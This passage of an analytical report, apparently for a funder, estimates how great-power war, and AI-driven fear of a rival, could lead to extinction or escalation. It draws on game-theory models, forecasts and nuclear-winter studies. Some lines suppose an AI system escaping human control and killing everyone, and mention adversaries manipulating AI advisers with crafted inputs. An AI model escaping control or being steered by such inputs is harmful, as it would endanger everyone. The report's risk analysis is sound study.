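Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes two camps. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe effects. Some of them found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age did. Scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories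 that design American nuclear weapons, think severe effects are unlikely.

Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement, because a nuclear first strike is less attractive if it causes a climate disaster that also harms the attacker. He may be right, but the laboratories' interests are not evidence of how high the smoke would rise. He also acknowledges that the university researchers' models rest on assumptions that need more testing.

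The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review of the evidence requested by the US Congress. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, ranging from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout.

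Much of the uncertainty the committee found concerns the fires. Researchers know too little about how much burnable material a modern city contains and whether rubble burns like a standing building. The fires of earlier wars may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. The amount of black carbon in smoke also varies, which affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises. The National Academies concluded that uncertainty is greatest about fire and emissions and about the effects on ecosystems and society, and warned that the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. It recommended that government agencies support projects that systematically compare researchers' models. A United Nations panel should report on the same subject in 2027.

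The committee didn't estimate how many people would die. *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post summarising its work, cites other researchers' estimates of one to five billion deaths. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, assuming international food trade stopped. But adaptation could greatly change the toll. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* discusses foods that could replace part of a lost harvest, and calls for field trials under conditions like a nuclear winter's.

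Even five billion deaths would leave more than three billion people alive. Some of them would live far from any target, with fisheries, livestock or crops that could survive the cold. Humans lived through the last ice age with stone tools, although the cold came on slowly and nobody depended on grain harvests.

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied the collapse of civilisation, examined a far worse case, in which 99.99% of people die and 800,000 survive. Suppose those survivors live in 80 separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 80 die out is

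0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,600. This is reassuring only if each group's fate is independent of the others'. If the same failed harvests or the same disease decided what happened to all of them, the chance could be close to 90%. Still, a war would have to kill 99.99% of humanity before the question arose.

Forecasters also think nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions of people than to cause extinction. Clare and Martin cited Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war with at least 1,000 detonations. These gave a 45% chance of more than four billion deaths, which Clare and Martin thought too high, and, on a similar question, a 2% chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next 100 years, and guesses that half of it comes from escalation in a major conflict.

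### What AI-designed weapons would change

An engineered pathogen could threaten humanity's survival more than a nuclear weapon, because it can copy itself and spread to countries that stayed out of the war. 80,000 Hours expects advances in biotechnology to make biological weapons cheaper, and says other states would find them harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. It also describes how a state facing catastrophic defeat might release a pathogen to try to win the war, then lose control of it.

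AI could make a pathogen capable of ending humanity more likely by speeding up weapons research. But to kill everyone, the pathogen would have to reach isolated islands and people who had shut themselves away, and the state that released it would need a vaccine or risk destroying itself. A rational government would have little use for such a weapon, so the danger comes mostly from accidents, failed bluffs and leaders with nothing left to lose.

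Autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones, are limited instead by their need for electricity, spare parts and factories. If people still provide these, the killing slows as those people die. The weapons could kill everyone only if machines also controlled the supply chain, in which case the catastrophe would be an AI takeover that began in a war.

Clare tried to put numbers on future weapons of all kinds in another 2022 essay. He thought it more likely than not that this century would bring powerful new ones. If there was a great-power war, he put the chance that someone would use them at 30–70%, and the chance that their use would then cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5–25%. Taking 50% for their invention, the chance of catastrophe given a war is between

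0.5 × 0.3 × 0.005 ≈ 0.08%

and

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

Some of that risk would exist without a war. For a century with no great-power war, Clare's guesses were 5–30% for use and 0.1–15% for catastrophe, which gives between 0.0025% and about 2%. A funder who wants to prevent war should count only the risk that war adds. That could be anywhere from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than six points, so Clare's model is too imprecise to show how large the direct risk is. He put the total chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100 at 1–2%, and attributed more than 99% of it to future weapons.

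### What the published estimates measure

The best-known estimates of the risk differ in size and in the kind of catastrophe they cover. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated existential risk over the following century, a broader category than extinction. He put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 and the total from all sources at 1 in 6. He also suggested that great-power war might account for about a tenth of that total, or about 1.7 percentage points, but this share includes every way in which the prospect of such a war makes other dangers worse.

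In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely human extinction was by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at prediction) put the chance of extinction through nuclear weapons at 0.074%, while the median nuclear expert put it at 0.55%.

The same people also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 4% and the experts' was 8%. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by these figures suggests that superforecasters gave such a disaster roughly a 2% chance of ending in extinction, and experts roughly 7%. Both are well below the 15% that Clare's original extinction risk requires.

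An 80,000 Hours profile gives a 0.05–2% chance that a war this century seriously damages humanity's long-term future. Clare wrote the first version of the profile, *Great power war* (2023). For the lower end, he assigned about a 0.005% chance of an extinction-level war to each of five sources of danger: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war. These add up to about 0.025%. He set the upper end at 1% because of the record of past wars and the chance that someone would use weapons of mass destruction. He then doubled both figures, guessing that lasting damage short of extinction adds about as much risk again.

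| Source | Date | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | next 100 years | 0.1% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential risk due to great-power war by any route | next 100 years | about 1.7% |
| Clare | 2022 | Extinction-level war | by 2100 | 0.95% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction through nuclear weapons | by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 2022 | Extinction through nuclear weapons | by 2100 | 0.55% |
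| 80,000 Hours | first published 2023 | Extinction-level war | this century | 0.025–1% |
| 80,000 Hours | first published 2023 | Existential catastrophe directly from war | this century | 0.05–2% |

Our funder cares about extinction, so the two existential figures from Ord and the last row are too broad. The nuclear figures don't fit either, because they leave out pathogens and AI. The most relevant estimate comes from five forecasters in a group called Samotsvety, who discussed Clare's essay. They put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.1%, a tenth of Clare's estimate, because they found it very hard to see how a war could kill everyone.

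About 0.1% seems the most reasonable single estimate for the direct route. It fits Clare's later view that his estimate might have been ten times too high, and it falls within the range from 80,000 Hours. Dividing it by Clare's 45% chance of a great-power war over the same period gives a c of about 0.2% for the direct route, so roughly one great-power war in 450 would kill everyone. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

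### War as a risk factor

Clare described three ways in which great-power relations affect existential risk. Tension can make other dangers worse even without fighting, a war can itself be an existential catastrophe, and a war can leave the world more likely to suffer one later.

The Cold War is the best evidence that tension between great powers is dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons, and accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people. Tension also makes cooperation harder, as when China broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan.

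Clare left this first pathway out of his numerical model because he was too unsure of it. He wasn't certain that more tension always means more risk. Frightened governments also invest in defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once.

Clare considered two dangers in the aftermath of a war. The first is that a victorious government might use surveillance and other technology to impose its values on the whole world permanently. He gave a worldwide totalitarian takeover after a war a 1% chance, and gave it a 1% chance of then becoming permanent, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. A funder who cares only about extinction can leave this risk out. The second danger is that another disaster strikes while humanity is still weak, which he thought was about as unlikely as the first.

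Ord's idea of an existential risk factor gives a way to measure such effects, by comparing the total existential risk the world faces now with the risk it would face if the factor were as low as possible. If the total is one in six and great-power war accounts for a tenth of it, eliminating the chance of such a war would cut the total from about 16.7% to 15%. Nobody can observe either number, but the comparison shows that the benefit of preventing war includes avoiding every catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without the war.

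Smaller wars may also raise the risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether conflicts such as civil wars and proxy wars, in which outside powers back opposite sides, could matter at least a tenth as much as great-power war. They look at whether, as AI advances, such conflicts increase the chance of great-power war, the harm from terrorism and the harm from losing control of AI.

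Kempkey and colleagues break the path from a small war to a great-power war into steps. A small war has to happen, great powers have to join on opposite sides, the fighting has to escalate, and attempts to calm it have to fail. No Cold War proxy war completed all four steps. They credit good crisis management for this, though it was sometimes only just good enough, and worry that AI will leave leaders less time to decide. They conclude that small wars probably make great-power war more likely and terrorism more harmful. They judge only the direction of these effects, not their size, and don't estimate the risk of great-power war at all.

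Their account of AI is more speculative, but it describes the mechanism that matters most for our funder. A government at war is short of time and people, so it has a strong reason to use a riskier AI system if the safer one is slower or less capable. It may also let the riskier system make decisions that humans used to make. A government fighting another great power would face the same pressures with more advanced systems and much more to lose.

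### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Suppose that rivalry between the United States and China leads developers in both countries to skip safety tests, and an AI system then escapes human control and kills everyone. Someone studying AI would classify this as AI takeover, while someone studying war could classify it under great-power rivalry. Both would be right about the cause, but adding their risk estimates together would count the same extinction twice.

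This distorts the totals. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 3% in a tense world and would be 2% in a calm one, and the direct risk from war is 0.5%. A report on AI would list the full 3%. A report on war might list 1.5%, which is the 0.5% from war itself plus the extra percentage point of AI risk that tension causes. Adding the two gives 4.5%, but the actual total is 3.5% (ignoring the tiny chance that both would have happened).

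The same problem affects comparisons between grants. In this example, a project that removed all the tension would, on its own, cut AI takeover risk by one percentage point. But if safety research had already halved that risk, to 1.5% in a tense world and 1% in a calm one, removing the tension would cut it by only half a point. A funder can credit each project with what it would achieve alone, but can't add those credits together to get their combined effect.

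Kempkey and colleagues point out that analysts can count the same risk more than once when pathways share a cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities. They add that treating pathways separately can make the estimate of total risk too low, because some pathways reinforce each other.

Only catastrophes that a war itself causes should count toward c. If developers cut corners in peacetime because they fear falling behind, preventing war while the race continued wouldn't remove the resulting danger. Cooperative AI research might also help to slow the race, which would be a good reason to fund it. But that would be an argument about AI safety, so the funder should compare it with other AI safety work.

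### Which route matters more

With a direct c of about 0.2%, the indirect route matters more only if a great-power war would add more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction from other causes. AI is the most likely source of such an increase. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. To add 0.2 percentage points, a war would have to raise the experts' figure by only about 7%, to 3.2%, but the superforecasters' figure by more than half, to 0.58%.

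An increase of 7% is plausible. A long war between the United States and China would pressure both governments to deploy AI systems before anyone understood them, and it would end most of their cooperation on safety. An increase of more than half is much harder to defend. So a funder who agrees with the AI experts should expect the indirect route to account for more of the risk, while one who agrees with the superforecasters should probably focus on the direct route.

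One serious reason for doubt is that a war might lower the risk from AI for a while, even as it killed millions or billions of people. A war over Taiwan could destroy or cut off the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, and a nuclear war could set AI development back by decades. Nobody has worked out whether the delay would outweigh the extra haste caused by war, and the answer could depend on how long the war lasted and who won.

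The indirect route probably matters more, because many of the people who would consider a grant like this one already think AI extinction is a serious possibility. This is only a moderate leaning, because the direct estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and researchers have barely begun to estimate the effect of war through the indirect route.

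## Fear of a rival's AI as a cause of preventive war

The third factor in the calculation, a, is AI's share of the risk of war. AI could add to that risk by accident, if an automated system misfired in a crisis. It could also lead to a preventive war, in which a government attacks while it still has a chance of winning because it fears that a rival's AI will soon make that rival unbeatable.

Fear of a rival's growing power is an old motive for war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Taylor counted only the wars that happened, so we can't infer from his claim how often a shift in power leads to war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

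### Why states fight when they could make a deal

Fearon starts from the fact that both sides lose something in a war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 20% of it. Each state can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. To explain the war, one has to explain why they didn't agree to such a split. It isn't enough to say that one state expected to gain more than it lost, because a deal could have given it the same gain without the losses.

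Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, or because the people who die are not the leaders who chose to fight. Fearon sets these cases aside, asks why rational leaders acting for their whole country would ever go to war, and finds two good answers.

One reason states may fail to reach a deal and go to war is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival doesn't. States have a reason to misrepresent this information because a state that seems stronger gets a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much more about Russia's forces in the Far East than Russia knew about Japan's. If the Russians had known how strong Japan was, they might have conceded more. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said it was strong, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

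The other answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't be trusted to keep it later. No court can force states to keep their promises. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that is weak now but rising has to buy off its stronger rival with promises about the future. Once it is strong, it will want to break them. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack first.

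Better information affects private-information problems and commitment problems differently. If private information is the only problem, two states that learned everything about each other would make a deal. But Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. In a commitment problem, accurate intelligence about a rival's rise can persuade a government to attack.

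AI could cause both of the problems that Fearon says lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's two causes to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem is the more dangerous.

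### A worked example

Suppose the two states now divide a prize of 1 every period, forever. War still permanently destroys 20% of it, and the winner keeps the rest. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning today. Next period its rival will have advanced AI, and the declining state's chance will fall to 0.05 and stay there.

Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a state values a prize next period compared with the same prize today. A state with a δ of 0.9 would accept 0.9 now in place of 1 next period, and a more patient state has a higher δ. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.4 in every period, which is worth

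0.4 / (1 − δ)

Now suppose the rising state offers the whole prize today to avoid a war. From the next period on, the declining state could get only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 by fighting, so the rising state will offer it no more than that. Peace is therefore worth

1 + 0.04δ / (1 − δ)

The declining state prefers war when δ is above 0.6 / 0.96 = 0.625. It would then rather have an even chance of a damaged prize for ever than the whole prize for one period and almost nothing afterwards. Both states would rather split the prize equally for ever than fight, since each would get 0.5 a period instead of an expected 0.4. But the rising state can't commit to that split, because in the next period it could demand 0.96 and get it.

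If war destroys 90% of the prize, the declining state can expect only 0.05 a period from fighting now and 0.005 from fighting later. One period with the whole prize is worth far more by comparison, so the threshold rises to about 0.955. A state more patient than that would still fight, because war now is ten times better than what it can expect later, though both are terrible.

The speed of the shift also matters. If a period lasts one year, a government that discounts the future by 3% a year has a δ of about 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.955, so it would choose even the war that destroys 90%. If a period lasts five years, the declining state could enjoy the whole prize for five years before losing it. The threshold is then equivalent to about 0.991 a year, and the same government would choose peace.

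The example follows Fearon in having the rising state make the offers. In Powell's model the declining state makes them, which changes the results a lot.

| War destroys | Rising state sets the terms | Declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the prize | war if δ is above 0.625 | war if δ is above about 0.79 |
| 90% of the prize | war if δ is above about 0.955 | never war |

The bottom right of the table is close to nuclear deterrence. After the shift, the rising state would win a war 95% of the time, but the winner would get only a tenth of the prize, so it could expect just 0.095 from fighting. A declining state that can set the terms offers its rival that much and keeps 0.905. Since its power to make war ruinous still protects it, it has no reason to attack now. In Powell's version, very patient states fight only if

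Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. Here Δ is 0.45, so a war that destroys more than about 31% of the prize is never worth starting. Much of the debate about AI and preventive war is therefore about whether a nuclear-armed state could still make war ruinous after its rival had advanced AI.

### How AI might give one state a decisive advantage

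A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect AI to produce such a lead think it will happen. In their view, AI systems first take over most AI research. Progress then speeds up so much that a lead of a few months keeps growing and nobody can catch up. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating or missile defences that few warheads get through. It can then easily disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and shut down their AI projects for good. They also assume the leader will be able to control its AI.

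Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win this race, proposed a way to avoid war with China. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence. He expected China to agree because it would know it had lost.

This plan faces the commitment problem, because Washington would be making its promise just when nobody could hold it to that promise any longer. If Beijing expected this, it would have the most reason to act before the race was decided. Rendall and colleagues make the related objection that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war.

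### Why a race could invite an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence from the assumptions of people who favour it. It assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care most about their own survival. The paper doesn't argue that these assumptions are true, but anyone who wants to race because of them should expect a rival to see the race as a threat to its existence, and a state that feels threatened in this way may rationally risk a war.

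Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The leader might keep its project secret, but the huge data centres it needs would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, in which case the race is close and the leader can't count on winning.

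Because an all-out nuclear war could destroy the rival as surely as losing the race, it might instead try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope the other side would also want to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely because they seem less likely to bring full retaliation. The rival would also have to attack before the AI was finished, so if it believed the AI would give the leader the advantage, it couldn't wait to see whether the leader would abuse it.

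The reasoning holds, but it depends on two large assumptions, so our funder can't use it to estimate how likely a preventive war is.

### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, then with physical strikes on data centres if those failed. Since every state would expect this, none would make the bid.

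In the worked example, the threat is meant to prevent the shift in power. If neither state gains the decisive advantage, each state's chance of winning stays at 0.5 and neither has a reason to fight a preventive war. The proposal would also work without trust, which its supporters consider a strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a later article in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them."

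But both sides would need to know what counts as a bid for dominance, which is hard to define when AI improves gradually. Spy planes could photograph missile sites in the Cold War, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or running an online shop. Sabotage would also have to work, and Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Even missiles might not stop it, because a trained model is a file that its owners can copy elsewhere.

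The biggest danger is a game of Chicken. One government might keep developing its AI because it thought its rival's threat to attack was a bluff, and the rival would then have to strike or show that the threat was empty. Making such threats official policy could reduce the number of AI races but make war more likely in the races that still happened. Nobody has tried this, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

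### Why fear of disaster might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a formal model in which governments don't slow down even if they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Two players each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins nearly everything, and there is some chance of a catastrophe that hits both equally. Each player expects the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision.

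Suppose the prize is worth 10 and, whoever deploys, there is a one-half chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. A player that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −50. So it deploys, although both players would do better, with a payoff of zero, if neither deployed. If each player would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, the expected payoffs are −495 and −500, and the player still deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss rises while the players' choice stays the same.

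This assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival will also hold back, which leaves both at zero. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (−50) = −45, the same as deploying. If the catastrophe is instead a loss of 1,000, waiting is worth −450 and deploying −495, so waiting is better. A small chance that the rival holds back is therefore enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan cites a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

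The players in Tan's model can't attack each other, so the model isn't evidence that a race leads to war. It bears on war indirectly, because a government that accepted it wouldn't expect its rival to slow down out of fear. If that government was too far behind to win the race, its only remaining options would be an agreement or force.

### Why governments might hold back

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear-armed, going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. In support, they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Patell and Guest report that researchers differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks et al. at the high end and Burdette et al. at the low end.

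The disagreement is partly about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Some analysts worry that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every warhead. But if a state fired 600 warheads and the defence stopped 99% of them, six would still arrive, and six destroyed cities would be an enormous loss to accept for winning an AI race. Fearon, whose theory of war helps explain why states might attack, argued in a 2025 RAND essay, *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, that nuclear states could answer such systems with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI could also help a state hide and protect its own weapons.

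Patell and Guest argue more generally that an AI-enabled advantage is decisive only if it reduces the expected damage from retaliation to a level the attacker can accept, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even a state with sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to gain such an advantage.

The lead might also take too long to build or end before the leader could use it. Fearon and other sceptics point out that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement, production and training before it changes a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual gains wouldn't give a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up. Spies might steal the leader's methods. Many experts expect AI to take over a lot of human work without producing any weapon that lets one country defeat all the others,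 a view Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine.

Leaders may also not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This could lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes a preventive war less likely, since leaders who think superintelligence is impossible have no reason to bomb a rival's data centres to prevent it.

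Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they cite American sales of advanced chips to China as a sign that even the United States isn't consistently racing. The tightening of chip controls in November 2026 has since weakened the evidence from chip sales.

These are strong reasons to expect no preventive war over AI in the next few years. I find the argument about nuclear retaliation the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. The argument that leaders don't believe in superintelligence is weaker, because their disbelief might not last. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither proves that American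 leaders expect superintelligence, but Beijing might conclude that they do.

### What a government would have to believe

Despite their doubts, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

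The comparison with 1962 is useful, but it also shows how high the bar is. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he still chose a naval blockade over an air strike. A government today would have much less to go on. To order a strike on a nuclear rival's data centres, it would have to believe that

- AI can give a state a decisive advantage;
- the rival is on track to get it soon;
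- the rival would use it to crush or dominate the other country;
- a strike would stop this, or delay it for long enough to matter;
- the strike probably wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

Multiplying the first three gives the chance of being dominated if the government does nothing. Multiplying that chance by the share of the danger a strike would remove gives the benefit of striking. If leaders think being dominated is exactly as bad as a nuclear war, they should strike only if this benefit is greater than the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. The figures below are made up to show how certain leaders would have to be to justify a strike.

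| Belief | Sceptical leader | Undecided leader | Convinced leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| If so, the rival is on track to get it | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| If it does, it would dominate us | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the danger a strike would remove | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war | 0.9% | 6% | 51% |

For a leader who thinks nuclear war is twice as bad as domination, the figures in the last row would be half as large. The table also leaves out the losses from a conventional war, and including them would lower the figures further.

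An undecided leader probably could not be confident that missiles hitting American or Chinese soil would carry less than a 6% chance of nuclear war. So a leader would probably order an open strike on data centres only if they were nearly convinced of all three of the first beliefs and had good reason to think the strike would work. A hidden cyberattack that ruined a training run is much easier to imagine, because even a sceptical leader might put its chance of causing a nuclear war below 0.9%. If a preventive war over AI happens, it will more likely start with sabotage that the victim answers with force than with a missile strike.

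China could also blockade Taiwan, whose factories make chips for American AI developers, and cut off their supply without attacking the American mainland. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war. This worries me more than strikes on data centres because China already has other reasons to want the island. A moderate fear of American AI might be enough to tip a decision that was already close.

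Fear of a decisive advantage can cause a war even if no such advantage is possible. The figures in the table are all a leader's beliefs, and the convinced leader strikes whether or not those beliefs are true. Patell and Guest make this point about American AI and give an example of how a rival could misread it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A rival could similarly mistake a commercial product for a secret government weapon.

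Private information makes such mistakes hard to correct. AI companies have a commercial interest in telling investors that superintelligence is close. If the US government told Beijing that it wasn't, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, since a country about to win would say the same thing. Showing Chinese inspectors the systems might settle the matter, but it could also give away secrets. Technical verification tools might ease this problem.

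The same uncertainty can also prevent a war. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. The rival may also expect any advantage to be temporary. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent war. In the table, if the undecided leader's belief that the rival would dominate falls from 50% to 25%, the chance of nuclear war the leader would accept falls from 6% to 3%.

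No published forecast estimates the risk of war from this cause alone, so any number is a guess. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that leaders in Beijing or Washington become convinced by the end of 2034 that the other country's AI poses a grave threat, and a one in ten chance that they then do something that leads to war. The chance of war from this cause would then be 1%. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 15%, so fear of a rival's AI would account for about 7% of that risk. Including a crisis over Taiwan in which that fear was one of several motives would raise this share.

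## AI systems in a crisis and the risk of unintended escalation

A war could grow out of a crisis that neither government meant to escalate, unlike a preventive war, which starts with a decision to attack. Two ships might collide near Taiwan, one might open fire, and the other side might fire missiles at the base that ship came from. AI could make such escalation more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide, giving them bad advice that they trust too much, acting without them, or causing an accident that looks like an attack.

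### Less time to decide

President Kennedy saw the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced his blockade on 22 October. Many of his advisers wanted an air strike at first, and those six days gave them time to reconsider. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race will speed up the automation of warfare and leave future leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. If China's military succeeds, American commanders will also have to respond faster or risk losing ships while they are still deciding what to do.

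Haste is dangerous because checking takes time. Suppose a warning system misses 1% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on any given day might be 1 in 10,000, an alarm means only a 9% chance that the attack is real. In a crisis that has raised the daily chance to 1 in 100, the same alarm gives

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

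If a second, independent system of the same quality then detects nothing, the chance falls from 91% back to 9%. Leaders who can't wait for the second reading have to decide based on the 91% estimate.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar later detected none. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

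If AI speeds up a war, it is more likely to do so at the opening, among ships, drones and computer networks, because it can't shorten the half hour or so that a long-range missile takes to fly between China and the United States. Both countries also have submarines armed with nuclear missiles, so neither has to launch at the first alarm. But Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch even if the fear was unjustified.

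### Bad advice and too much trust in it

An AI adviser might summarise intelligence for a president, estimate what the other side intends and recommend a response. It could be wrong in ways its users don't notice. Rendall and colleagues expect AI abilities to advance unevenly, so a system excellent at most tasks might still miss something people grasp at once. They add that adversaries can manipulate today's leading systems with cleverly written inputs. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, has argued that in 1962 a system built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

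Military crews have trusted automated judgements too much before. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The batteries' computers had wrongly classified the jets as enemy missiles, and the crews had little time to question the classifications.

A president has more time and more sources than a missile crew. But if the intelligence summary, the forecast of enemy behaviour and the list of options all come from similar AI systems, they may share the same mistake and seem to confirm one another. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

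### Weapons and software that act on their own

When 200 small drones attack a ship, a human can't approve each shot. The commander sets rules in advance and software applies them, as with software that defends computer networks. The danger is that two opposing systems could react to each other faster than anyone can step in. Something similar happened in May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Most of that value came back within the hour, and stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt two navies.

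Rendall and colleagues also consider whether a government might let AI decide on a nuclear launch. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation after a strike that had killed the leadership. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground and fears it won't be able to retaliate. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will stay in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their promise.

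The United States and China seem much more likely to delegate military decisions to AI systems below the nuclear level. Commanders have strong reasons to automate defence against drones and cyberattacks, but hardly any to hand over the decision to launch nuclear missiles.

### An accident that looks like an attack

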